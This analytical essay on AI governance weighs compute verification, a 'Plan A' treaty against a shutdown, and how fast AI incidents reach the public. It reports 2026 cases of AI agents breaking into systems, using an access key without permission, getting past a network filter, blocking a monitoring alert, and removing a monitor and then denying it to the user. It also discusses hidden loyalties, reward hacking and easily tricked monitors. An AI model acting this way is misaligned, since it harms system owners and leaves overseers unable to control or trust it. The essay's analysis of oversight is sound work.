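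Kimpson and colleagues measured these ranges on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, the power record couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the chips' declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because the hidden work might use a simpler number format that the chips process faster. This upper limit is deliberately cautious, since a cheater might not be able to get every advantage at once, but a schedule designed to match the expected energy use still hid at least 41 percent. With the strictest additional conditions, including re-running the declared work, the upper limit fell to 5.9 percent.

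If 41 percent of the work in a 100,000-chip datacenter were hidden, that would be the work of 41,000 chips. If each chip did 400 trillion useful operations a second, they would need about 70 days to reach the 10²⁶ operations that American states use to define a frontier model. If 5.9 percent were hidden, the hidden work would come to about 7 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, which is too few for a frontier model by that definition but enough for many experiments.

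The evidence for the training detector is weaker than the percentages suggest, because it comes from simulated datacenters. In the simulations, training had also taken over the main workload, which accounted for 90 percent of peak power. A company that trained on a small part of the datacenter would leave a fainter signal. The AI Futures Project's plan depends on inference-only datacenters, but its *Plan A* suggestions for further research list the equipment to convert existing datacenters as still needing work.

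A company could also misuse the datacenter without training anything there. It could have the approved model write code for better AI, or generate answers to use in a training run elsewhere. Re-running the work would confirm that the approved model produced the output, but a person or an AI would have to read the output to see what it was for. To catch this, inspectors need access to customers' conversations, or software that searches them and reports only suspicious ones.

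Engineers can reduce the remaining uncertainty, but governments have to decide how much to accept. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections. An American senator who opposed an AI treaty could similarly point to the last 5.9 percent and call the agreement unverifiable.

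### Stopping large-scale research altogether

Governments could make inspectors' job easier by banning all large-scale AI research. Inspectors wouldn't have to decide whether a training run was safe or used a permitted method, because any large run would be illegal. Chip declarations and physical inspections would be enough, so companies could keep all their existing algorithms secret.

MIRI favours such a halt. It accepts that even these inspections could leak sensitive information and that a halt would be costly for the industry and financial markets, but it thinks racing to superintelligence would be worse.

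Nate Soares of MIRI calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen, but he doubts it would work as written. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, he argues that people working with AIs on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. He thinks the correct answer is likely to be that nobody can safely build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, and that people who had come so far would be unlikely to listen. His best hope for Plan A is that it would produce evidence frightening enough to make governments switch to a shutdown.

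If Soares is right, better inspections and more published research wouldn't be enough, because the danger would come from honest mistakes about alignment as well as from cheating. But his argument depends on how hard alignment is, which nobody knows. Someone who expects researchers to solve it in ten years would see less reason to stop.

The AI Futures Project's main objection is that a shutdown would be unstable and hard to build support for. Companies and citizens would give up the benefits of better AI for as long as it lasted, and each new government would face pressure to leave the agreement. If the agreement collapsed, the race could resume at full speed. Under Plan A, the economy would keep growing and governments would share some of the gains with their citizens, which the group thinks would make people more willing to support the deal.

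This may be true, but Plan A isn't very stable either. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the scenario's own analysis gives the deal about a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. The group would have to show that a shutdown would be considerably less stable than that. Raymond Arnold, another participant in the debate, thinks much of the choice between the plans depends on how long each deal would last.

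A shutdown also makes a hidden project more valuable. Under Plan A, a secret project with 100,000 chips would compete with far better models running in declared datacenters. During a shutdown, everyone else's models would stay the same while the secret project slowly improved its own. Some supporters of a shutdown would therefore also destroy many existing chips and the machines that make new ones. Inspectors could fairly easily confirm that a large chip factory had closed, but governments would give up computing power that hospitals, banks and ordinary companies might want.

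Banning chip-intensive research doesn't stop people from looking for better algorithms on a few chips or a whiteboard. To stop that too, a government would need to watch the researchers themselves, which would be far more intrusive. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how to verify limits on research and warns that studying verification could also teach people how to evade those limits.

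### Limiting chips and letting algorithms improve

Under Plan A, companies would build many chips, which Tom Davidson calls "dry tinder" for a renewed race. The AI Futures Project hopes to deter such a race by ensuring that each country could destroy the other's datacenters, a threat it calls mutually assured compute destruction. Davidson's concern suggests a simpler agreement that would limit how many chips each country could own or add each year, much as earlier treaties limited missiles.

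The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a limit on chips would be easier to enforce than its own plan. Inspectors could verify a limit on chips through declarations, counts and visits, without seeing any algorithms. To enforce a limit on algorithms, inspectors would have to know which methods companies were using, and their governments could learn those methods from them. A country that cares most about secrecy should therefore prefer to limit chips.

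Fewer chips would also slow research, because researchers need them for experiments. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that a tenfold cut in the compute available for AI research would make an intelligence explosion take about six times as long, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8 times. The group says much of its uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now.

The limit would become weaker as algorithms improved. If the compute needed for the same training run fell by two-thirds each year, about 11,000 chips could do after two years what had once taken 100,000. Governments that wanted to hold AI at the same level would have to keep lowering the limit. They could still count the chips in declared datacenters, but they would also have to look for smaller and smaller hidden ones. *How to Catch a GPU* finds that even unconcealed sites become much harder to detect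 below about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

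## How soon outsiders need to know

An inspector can prove that a company carried out a forbidden training run and still be too late to do anything about it, because the model already exists. A delay in detection matters most if AI is improving quickly, or if a company uses a new model internally long before announcing it.

### An AGI that only a few people know about

Kokotajlo argued in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025) that a company could have AGI for months before the public heard about it. He guessed that companies typically announced a frontier capability three to nine months after they first had it. He expected leaders of an AGI project to keep quiet for longer because they would fear a public backlash, harder competition or a government shutdown. They could also use the AGI to automate their research, so fewer people would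 have to know about it.

He thinks this secrecy would make people more likely to lose control of AI. A few dozen people would have to work out whether the new systems were trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of their worries to take seriously. For example, engineers might propose retraining a model so that people could monitor its thoughts, which would take time and money and make the model somewhat less capable. The executives might well refuse, and almost nobody outside these two groups would know enough to object.

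Engineers can fix many failures once they notice them, but a model with the wrong goals may try to stop anyone from noticing. Kokotajlo thinks a single failure of this kind could be catastrophic once models are more capable than people and have broad access to a company's systems.

Even if the AI did exactly what its owners wanted, those few people would have unprecedented power, which they could use to take over the government. Kokotajlo also worries about lesser temptations, such as leaders asking their AIs how to avoid a trial for earlier reckless decisions. He expects a company to tell the president early, because a president who already knows the secret is more likely to see a whistleblower as a traitor.

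Kokotajlo used to think openness would make the race more dangerous. He changed his mind because he now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can anyway, and expects the Chinese government to find out whatever the American public is told. He would make companies disclose a model's capabilities before releasing it. Once an internal model reached a certain score, the company would publish its best internal results. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to every model still in internal use, and employees could criticise the safety case in public without asking permission. He accepts that some dangerous people would also learn things sooner.

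A commenter on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* doubts that earlier notice would spread power more widely. He argues that whoever chooses a superintelligence's goals would have the power, and that telling the government might only move that choice from the company to the president. This is a good objection to telling only the president and a weaker one to telling everyone, though the public would still need some way to act on what it learned.

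Kokotajlo's three to nine months was a guess, and the newer evidence is patchy. Anthropic reportedly used Mythos for a month before the US government knew about it. That is shorter than Kokotajlo's range, but the public may have learned of the model later than officials did. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website on 18 June 2026, and the public learned of it 98 days later, which is at the low end of the range.

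OpenAI described the model as experimental and never intended for release, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). A law that requires a report only at release would not cover a model like this, which can be used internally without ever being released.

### What a few months' delay costs

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. If this length doubles every *T* months, the current system can complete tasks 2^(*d*/*T*) times as long as the system described in a report *d* months old could.

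Anthropic said in June 2026 that the length of tasks models can complete doubles roughly every four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found a doubling time of 4.2 months using a stricter version of METR's measure, which counts tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. METR's own figures from January 2026 show a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and 196 days since 2019. The table shows how far behind a report would be at three of these rates.

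| Age of the report | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 1.06 times | 1.04 times | 1.03 times |
| One month | 1.3 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| Three months | 2.0 times | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| Nine months | 8.4 times | 4.8 times | 2.6 times |

Suppose a report says that a company's best model can do a task that takes a person eight hours. If that task length doubles every four months, the company's best model will be able to do a 13-hour task when the report is three months old, and a 38-hour task, about a week's work, when it is nine months old. A regulator still relying on the report then would think the model could only do a day's work.

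These figures are rough. In March 2026 METR corrected an error that had inflated recent models' results by as much as a quarter. It also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it's hard to tell whether the best models are still on the trend. A model that can do tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous. Progress also comes in jumps, so a three-month-old report can still be up to date if the company hasn't finished a better model since.

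Delays in reporting would also matter more when research moves faster. A three-month-old report would still be fairly accurate under a treaty that slowed AI down, but it could be badly out of date if a company were secretly using AGI to automate its research, as Kokotajlo fears.

### How late people learned about the incidents of 2026

Several AI agents broke rules or hacked into other people's computers in 2026, and the dates show how long it took anyone outside the companies to find out.

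| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When those affected knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models breach three organisations during tests | From April | By 30 July | Unclear | 30 July |
| OpenAI agents take over a dormant German wiki | Spring | Weeks before the public | Unclear | Early September, from Reuters |
| An OpenAI model uses an exposed access key without permission | Unclear | 25 May | Unclear | 16 September |
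| An OpenAI agent breaks into the Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | Emailed 10 September, read 11 September | 24 September |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, without OpenAI's help | 16 July, from Hugging Face |
| An OpenAI agent gets past a network filter during training | 20 September | By 25 September | Unclear | By 25 September |

The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the attack and Fortune's coverage of it. Anadolu Agency reported the Anthropic breaches, and the Press Trust of India reported the incident of 20 September. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also disclosed incidents months after they happened.

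The case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, has the best records because a minister gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. OpenAI had asked an agent to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. When the agent couldn't find the answer, it broke into the portal and read internal files.

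According to the documents used in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, 55 days after it happened, and waited another 29 days to tell the government. Together, these periods make up the 84 days in the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the public learned of the break-in 14 days later, when the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced it.

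OpenAI caused most of the delay, but the government added to it. The company had emailed an address where the public sends security tips. Staff checked it once a day, and it attracted hoaxes. They took almost 36 hours to see the message and four more days to confirm the flaw. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September, nine days after the email.

The emails also show that ministers' staff worried OpenAI might announce the break-in before the government was ready. The agency's security chief wrote that he would ask the company to publish nothing without mutual agreement. Telling a government early can therefore delay public disclosure, because it gives the government a say in when the news comes out.

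Ministers called the impact minor, and nobody has found evidence that the agent saw patients' records. The case is better evidence of how slowly information travels than of how much harm the delay did. A more capable agent could have done much more harm in those 84 days.

### Slow detection and slow disclosure

A reporting deadline can't help until a company knows that something has happened. New York's 72-hour limit, for example, starts when a company learns of an incident. If OpenAI had followed that rule, Australia would have heard by 15 August, 58 days after the break-in instead of 84. To avoid the remaining 58-day delay, OpenAI would have needed to notice its agent sooner.

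OpenAI found the break-in only because the attack on Hugging Face had prompted it to search through billions of old agent runs. Hugging Face had detected that attack itself and disclosed it four days before OpenAI realised its agents were likely responsible. In both cases, better monitoring would have helped more than a stricter reporting deadline.

OpenAI said in its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), that it should have responded better. According to IT-Online, the company also said its current monitoring would have caught the Medicare agent and urgently alerted staff.

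But two incidents in early October give some reason for doubt. TRT Haber's *OpenAI’ın yapay zekaları kendi güvenlik denetimini devre dışı bıraktı* reports that on 3 October a model called Sol, told not to send messages, applied this to monitoring notices too and blocked an automatic alert to the security team. Three days later a model called Astra removed a monitoring system while making software match a reference, then told the user it hadn't. OpenAI eventually found both cases, but acknowledged that its systems had not automatically stopped either model.

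The German wiki episode is a clearer case of slow disclosure. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI officials knew what the agents had done and chose to say nothing. The company later said that it hadn't considered the episode a security incident, and that the agents' behaviour resembled behaviour it had already reported. It also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a software distribution service, only after others had reported it.

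Existing rules didn't clearly require OpenAI to say anything about the wiki. The company had signed the EU's voluntary code, which sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. But a wiki full of AI agents fits neither category well, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out.

On 16 September OpenAI published rules for itself, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with reports on six older cases. OpenAI had discovered three of them on 25 May, 9 July and 9 August, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, so the public learned of them 114, 69 and 38 days later. One of the six dated from October 2025, about eleven months before publication.

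The new rules should speed up simple cases. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks, including two for simple cases. OpenAI aims to publish cases that need little further work within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. If the twelve-day target had applied from the day of discovery, the public would have heard about the case of 25 May by mid-June.

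OpenAI has set no fixed timetable for publishing complex cases. These include many that affect someone outside the company, and OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have been one of them, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The company may therefore take longest to publish the cases that matter most. Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI intends to give an initial notice of these cases "as soon as possible", which is sensible but not a deadline. A long investigation is a good reason to publish the full report late, but OpenAI could still promise a first notice within a few days.

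### When a delay is worth having

The best reason to delay telling outsiders is to leave time to fix a flaw, as in coordinated vulnerability disclosure. OpenAI's *outbound coordinated disclosure policy* applies this practice to flaws the company finds in other people's software, and the company keeps those flaws off public lists by default.

Australia's government took the Medicare portal offline on 15 September and told the public nine days later. Announcing the flaw while the portal was still online would have invited other attacks. That risk is no reason to keep the flaw from the government, because the portal stayed online for 34 days after OpenAI recorded the break-in, and anyone else who discovered the flaw could have used it.

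The same policy may help explain the email that angered Albanese. Under it, OpenAI generally reports flaws through whatever channel the recipient provides, and the company wrote to the agency's public tip address about a "security vulnerability". This approach is reasonable when a researcher notices a mistake in someone's code, but it is a poor way to tell a government that your own AI has broken into its computers.

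A company may also want to check the facts before alarming people. OpenAI said it spent the weeks between August and September "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Early accounts are often wrong. METR's investigators, for example, misunderstood part of the Hugging Face attack until their third visit to OpenAI.

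In the Medicare case, though, a month of checking did not produce a final account. OpenAI said in an email on 10 September that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. In a statement on 28 September, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in between. If so, it could have sent a provisional warning in August and corrected it later. The agency could then have searched its own logs, which OpenAI couldn't see.

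False alarms are also easier to manage when only a few people hear them. A government security team investigates dubious warnings every day, but a false public warning might damage a company's reputation and make people less likely to believe the next one. This supports telling the people affected at once and giving the public a short, cautious notice soon after.

The third reason to delay is to protect a training method until it loses some of its value. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, as in the RAND team's figures, rivals three months behind a company need about 1.3 times as much compute as it does to get the same result, and rivals a year behind need about 2.8 times as much.

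A year's delay would make test results much less useful. At the four-month doubling rate, they would describe a model that could do tasks only an eighth as long as the current one can. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a company can reasonably publish its methods late as long as it publishes its models' capabilities early.

### What each audience could still change about a training run

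A government could combine these ideas in a staged schedule. Auditors would watch a company's work live, the government would hear about important events within days, and the public would hear within months.

Suppose a company trains a model for 90 days, uses it internally for another 90 and then releases it. On day 20, an agent breaks out of its sandbox, the closed environment it is supposed to work in, and copies files to an outside server. The table shows what people can still influence, depending on when they hear about the incident.

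| Who hears, and how soon | Day they hear | What they could still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors, live | 20 | Whether the agent keeps running, and whether the company preserves the evidence |
| Government, within three days | 23 | Whether training continues, and who else gets a warning |
| Government, within a month | 50 | The last 40 days of training, and the conditions for internal use |
| Public, after three months | 110 | The rest of the internal use, and the release |
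| Public, after nine months | 290 | Restrictions on a model already on sale, and rules for later ones |

Only live monitoring could stop the agent itself. OpenAI describes a long-running model that took an hour to find a weakness in its sandbox and then posted its work on a public website. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days, so a government that required reports within 72 hours might have heard about it just as it ended.

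Auditors who see a break-out live still need someone with the power to act. METR can tell Anthropic what it has found but can't stop a training run. If the company disagreed with its auditors on day 20 and the government didn't hear about it until day 23, the run would continue for those three days. The government could then order a pause, if the law allowed it. Auditors therefore need a quick way to reach the government, but the government doesn't need to watch everything live.

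None of these delays is short enough for outsiders to influence whether the run begins. To do that, they would have to hear about the company's plans beforehand, as the US government briefly required. The public could be told too, since this would help rivals much less than releasing the code would.

OpenAI's pause in training during the summer of 2026 shows why timing matters. Sam Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, Heath reported that OpenAI had paused training of Astra for two weeks and still had a larger run on hold. By then it was too late for outsiders to argue about whether two weeks was long enough for Astra, but they could still press OpenAI on which safeguards it should have before starting the larger run.

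Three months could be a reasonable time for the public to wait for the details of a method or a full investigation, but it is a long time to wait for news that a much more capable model exists. If the public had to wait nine months for that news, a staged schedule would come close to the situation Kokotajlo warned about, except that the small group who knew would include some auditors. His proposal to publish results when an internal model reaches a certain score would avoid this, because a company couldn't delay the news by delaying the release.

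Governments may want to postpone disclosure too, as the Australian emails suggest. A schedule would be more reliable if each item became public on a fixed date unless someone gave a public reason for delaying it. A company could still ask for two more weeks to fix a flaw, but its request would be public.

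## Whether wider access improves decisions and limits abuse of power

Telling the public early about a dangerous model helps only if someone then makes a better decision. Outsiders have to notice the problem, people have to agree on what it means, and someone with authority has to act. The AI Futures Project expects publication to help at each step, partly because officials would no longer depend on experts whose employers profit from the answer.

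The table uses invented numbers to show how the steps combine.

| | Someone notices | People agree on what it means | Someone acts | All three happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a small audit team can look | 60% | 50% | 40% | 12% |
| Everyone can look | 90% | 50% | 40% | 18% |
| Only a small team can look, but the government acts more readily | 60% | 50% | 80% | 24% |
| Everyone can look, and they disagree more | 90% | 35% | 40% | 13% |

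In the last row, publication achieves almost nothing, because more readers produce more competing analyses and officials can pick the one they like. Publication can also cause a public scandal that pushes a reluctant government to act, an advantage the table leaves out.

### What outsiders have found so far

Outsiders with good access can find weaknesses in a company's safeguards. According to 80,000 Hours, METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic and found excessive permissions, cloud jobs that ran outside the company's monitoring, and monitors that were trivial to trick. He also found that the best models were still too bad at key parts of an attack to do much damage.

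This is good evidence for deep access, but one person did the work, so we can't infer much from it about what thousands of readers would add. Within METR, a wider circle of colleagues raised points that a very small group had missed, which suggests that a few more readers help. Nobody has tested whether the benefit continues when the whole world can read the same material.

The public version of METR's work also left out things that a regulator might have wanted. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR says it sometimes dropped unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to its main conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies, so an official could not have learned from the report which one had the weakest controls.

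Readers of the same report can also form different impressions of it. METR wrote that agents inside the companies could "plausibly" start small rogue deployments, but 80,000 Hours' summary omits "plausibly". *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter article, used the findings to argue that Congress should require outside evaluation.

Congress had passed no such law by late November, six months after METR published its report, but that is a short time for Congress. Anthropic gave METR much deeper access in October. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face by then, so it is hard to tell how much the report contributed to Anthropic's decision.

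METR wants to repeat the exercise, and its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that periodic assessments of a whole company look much more promising than checking one model when it goes on sale. A second assessment could also show whether the company had fixed the problems outsiders found the first time.

Public information sometimes gets little attention. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), by Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, lists rules on AI chips that the Trump administration introduced in January 2026. Among other things, chipmakers had to check customers' identities and have outside laboratories test the chips' performance. Alexander follows chip news a little and doesn't remember hearing about the rules at the time. As far as he knows, the people who later called Plan A's chip controls a threat to freedom had expressed no opinion on the January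 rules.

Even when people notice a danger in time, they may not act. In February 2026 a gunman killed eight people in Canada. OpenAI had banned his ChatGPT account months earlier over posts about gun violence, and about a dozen employees had debated whether to tell the police. Some saw signs of real danger, but the company's leaders decided the posts didn't meet their threshold of a credible or imminent plan. After the shooting, Canada's AI minister summoned OpenAI executives to discuss that threshold. A clearer rule about when to call the police might have helped. Letting more people read the posts would have been a bad remedy, since few people want companies to publish private conversations.

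Telling Australia's government about the Medicare break-in improved the response. The government took the portal offline five days after OpenAI's email, because its staff could confirm the flaw and already had the power to shut down the website. A government that learned of a dangerous training method would usually lack both advantages, since experts might disagree about the danger and the method might belong to a company in another country.

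### A Chinese discovery in 2031

One example is AI 2040's dispute over continual learning, which would let a model learn on the job. A Chinese company's early results alarm outsiders because engineers currently make a safety case by studying a model before release, and this no longer works if the model can pick up new abilities afterwards. Covert projects would also benefit.

In the scenario, Chinese regulators think the work is fine, while American regulators and outside risk assessors want to ban it. The dispute reaches the American president, who calls Xi Jinping. They bargain, threaten each other and yell until Xi agrees to a ban that also applies to the United States. Countries in the scenario would ban practices that most of them consider unsafe, with each country's view weighted by its bargaining power.

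This outcome was written into the scenario, so it isn't evidence that publication leads to good decisions. According to Astral Codex Ten, the scenario assumes that America "makes only good choices" while other countries behave naturally. Friedman objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy depends on.

Publication would settle some of the facts in this dispute, because both governments could see how much data the new model needs and test whether its behaviour changes as it learns. They could still disagree about how much danger to accept for the sake of economic growth, and everyone else could copy the method while they argued.

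*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that an international agreement should leave countries with fewer things to fight over. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a procedure for settling disputes that is meant to produce different results than a contest of strength would. Plan A has no such procedure and relies only on the threat of mutually assured compute destruction.

The essay also argues that this threat would work less well than nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect incoming missiles, but warnings about dangerous AI would come from experts, who notoriously disagree. A country might also carry out the threat for unrelated reasons. For example, if China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's did, China could gain an advantage by destroying everyone's chips.

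Kokotajlo replied below the essay that the group had debated how much structure to impose and thought it had made the best choice. He invited critics to propose something better and said the group might work on it later. He wrote that research transparency and the mutual threat would be a significant improvement on the present, even if countries had to muddle through case by case. The essay's writer answered that leaders would be reluctant to sign a deal that put their economies at a rival's mercy without a procedure for settling disputes.

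Kokotajlo is right to compare Plan A with the present, in which Americans might not hear of the Chinese method until a product using it went on sale. But the plan would also give each government a new way to cripple the other's economy. It is fairly clear that the two governments would argue better with shared evidence, but less clear that they would be safer if they had both the evidence and that threat.

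They could reduce the danger by agreeing on some answers in advance. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, Vitalik Buterin suggests that supporters and opponents of a slowdown choose a set of triggers, such as unemployment above 25 percent, and agree to take a slowdown much more seriously if enough of them occur. People who expect no crisis could accept this because they think they will never have to act on it. Mowshowitz likes the idea in theory but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, since people have often ignored warning signs they once considered obvious.

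The United States and China could agree before 2031 that no company may release a model that continually learns while in use until both countries have approved a way to test it. The country that expected to make more discoveries would have more to lose from such a rule, but it might still prefer the rule to a dispute backed by threats to its datacenters.

### Studies a company might avoid

Publishing everything could also lead companies to do only the safety work that makes them look good, which would leave less evidence to publish. The AI Futures Project calls this "safety theater" and lists it as one of the main drawbacks of total research transparency.

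Suppose a company is considering a test for deception, which it values at $60 million because the test might help engineers fix a flaw. There is a 20 percent chance of an alarming result, which would cost the company $500 million in lost sales if it became public. If the company must publish the result, the expected cost is $100 million, so the test isn't worth running. If it can report privately to auditors, with a 10 percent chance of a leak, the expected cost falls to $10 million and the test is worth running.

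But under total research transparency, outsiders could buy compute and run the test. If there is a 70 percent chance that someone else would, the company's own test adds only $30 million to the expected cost, so running it makes sense again. The company might even want to find the flaw before a competitor does. Safety theater would therefore be a bigger problem for tests that outsiders can't afford or don't think of.

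Private reporting makes companies more willing to take part, but it can also lead auditors to soften their public findings. METR let companies leave its pilot silently at any point before they approved the release of their information. All four stayed, and METR was able to read their models' raw chains of thought. METR then had to maintain good relations with them, which is one reason its public report was gentler than it might have been. Even so, private reporting informs at least a few people, who would learn nothing if the company avoided the test.

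A law could require every company to run a standard set of tests, so that none could avoid an awkward result by not testing for it. It could also let auditors see the results first and publish them on a fixed date. Such a law would do less for new kinds of research, because it couldn't require tests that haven't been invented yet.

### Secret loyalties and biased regulators

The AI Futures Project's second main reason for publication is that it would make abuse of power harder. One abuse it fears is a secret loyalty, a hidden tendency in a model to serve its developer or a government at the user's expense. A company has to train some values into a model, so it can hide a loyalty just by withholding part of the training from outsiders. As more people rely on AI for news, business and legal advice, a small slant in a popular model could affect a whole country.

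Under total research transparency, if a company lied about its model's goals, people could use the public training records to uncover the lie. A government that ordered a company to build a loyalty into its model would face the same risk of exposure, unless the American and Chinese governments agreed to hide it. The group says this transparency "basically kills this threat".

That is too confident, because most of the training data would sit in the database that only AIs can read. A commenter on *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* points out that models still reward hack, meaning they game their tests instead of doing the task, even though companies probably work hard to keep this out of their training. If companies can't find a fault they want to remove, outsiders may struggle to find one that someone has deliberately hidden. The AI that searches the data could also have the same loyalty,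 especially if the same company made it.

A model can also favour its developer without anyone having planned it. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before it answered controversial questions. xAI said the model had reasoned that it should align itself with the company, and changed the model's instructions. Internal records might not have revealed this behaviour, because there was no order to find. Users discovered it because they could see what the model searched for.

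Publication should help more with biased regulators. Suppose an official blocks a company's model and the company accuses him of punishing it for its politics. That may be true, or he may be protecting people from a real danger while the company tries to discredit him. A court has a much better chance of telling which if it can see how the company trained and tested the model and can compare it with competitors' models.

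American officials already restrict AI models with little public evidence. According to Alexander, the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable because it feared people would use the model for hacking and terrorism, then lifted the ban after Anthropic promised more safeguards. The AI Futures Project notes that when the government uses export controls to block a model, the public can't tell whether that model was more dangerous than its competitors. Publishing the evidence would make such decisions easier to challenge in the United States, but would help much less in China, where courts answer to the ruling party.

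People would also have more companies to choose from if shared algorithms helped others catch up. Alexander reports that the group forecasts about ten companies in three to six countries, each with at least a quarter of the leader's compute, by 2035 if governments adopt Plan A. A citizen whose government slanted its AI might then use a foreign model, although Alexander concedes that a government can often make foreign companies block its citizens.

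### The danger from a government that can see all the chips

Plan A's critics think governments are a greater danger than AI companies. Krier argues that states enabled most of the horrors of the past, and that the plan would give them the structures they need for repression. Governments would have monitoring devices on datacenter networks and could shut down 90 percent of training compute. He says the verification system is mainly for catching countries that cheat, and does little to prevent a government from abusing it. He thinks power would still be too concentrated if it moved from companies to the state.

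Ramez Naam, a technology writer whom Mowshowitz quotes, accepts that the plan is well intentioned but calls its proposals "profoundly authoritarian". He thinks they violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect Americans' free speech and bar unreasonable searches. He would keep power divided among many private actors and governments that can check one another.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* gives the most specific version of this argument. Under its plan, governments would be able to read the data passing through inference datacenters, and it predicts that almost the whole economy will depend on those datacenters. The plan allows up to 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide to run inference with a full guarantee that operators keep no records, another 100 million with a weaker, probabilistic guarantee, and 100 billion with none. If companies used all three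 allowances, 99.9 percent of this computing would have no privacy guarantee. The plan also bans new advanced open-weight models, so people couldn't avoid monitoring by running the best AI on their own machines.

The essay adds that governments could easily drop the privacy rules. Each country could punish the other for leaving the compute agreement, but nobody would punish either for spying on its own citizens. A commenter under the essay argues more generally that any plan that spreads power has a similar version that leaves power with the people carrying it out, and that they would prefer that version. China might ask why it should accept Plan A when it could have Plan A without privacy.

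The AI Futures Project answers that governments already have most of this power. The US president can use the Defense Production Act to direct a company and export controls to block its models, and the group says officials can already see what happens in datacenters if they want to. The monitoring it proposes would let the public and foreign governments see this too. Kokotajlo thinks surveillance would be worse under every alternative except a shutdown, because fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would know less about it.

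The group's response to Krier is only partly convincing. A commenter notes that a president who tries to use these powers today uses up political capital and may lose in court. Devices that are already in place would make spying easier, even if they gave the government no new legal authority. A member of the group concedes that Plan A would involve governments more than they are now, and that this is a real downside for anyone who expects it to go badly.

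Alexander defends the chip rules by comparing them with American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax. The drug rules require factories and buyers to register and accept inspections, which annoys doctors and patients but hasn't created a police state. He estimates that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile to the 95th in a ranking of American industries by how annoying their regulations are. Phones and laptops wouldn't need a licence. But he considers the ban on new open-weight models a real loss of freedom.

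The comparison fits counting chips better than it fits reading what the chips process, because a pharmacy's register doesn't record its customers' conversations. Alexander replies that companies already read some conversations, as OpenAI did before the Canadian shooting, and that Plan A would at least let some consumers use AI without leaving a record. But he agrees that a less idealistic government could adopt the ban on open weights without the duty to publish algorithms, which would leave people with less power than they have now.

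Governments could avoid some of this danger by separating the two kinds of monitoring. They need records from the datacenters that train models in order to publish research, but those records needn't include private conversations. Kokotajlo says Plan A would still work reasonably well without the open-weights ban and with far more private inference. The added privacy would make it harder to check what an inference datacenter was doing, so governments would have to accept a greater risk of cheating.

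### How much depends on how powerful AI becomes

Buterin thinks the two sides mainly disagree about the technology. He would be closer to Plan A's supporters if he were confident that superintelligence would arrive around 2030, because every other option would then be even more naive. Timothy Lee, a journalist, doubts that superintelligence would be close to omnipotent, and describes an "epistemic chasm" between people who share his doubt and people who think it would be. Naam says he would change his mind if he saw evidence of very fast progress, a risk of losing control, and AI that plausibly wanted to act against society.

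Suppose Plan A would cut the chance of a catastrophe by 20 percentage points if superintelligence is coming soon. Suppose it would also raise the risk of an equally bad tyranny by 2 points if AI remains ordinary and by 10 points if AI becomes superintelligent, because a government would then have a more powerful tool. On these numbers, the plan is worthwhile only if superintelligence is more than about 17 percent likely. People who accept all these numbers could therefore still disagree about the plan because they disagree about how likely superintelligence is.

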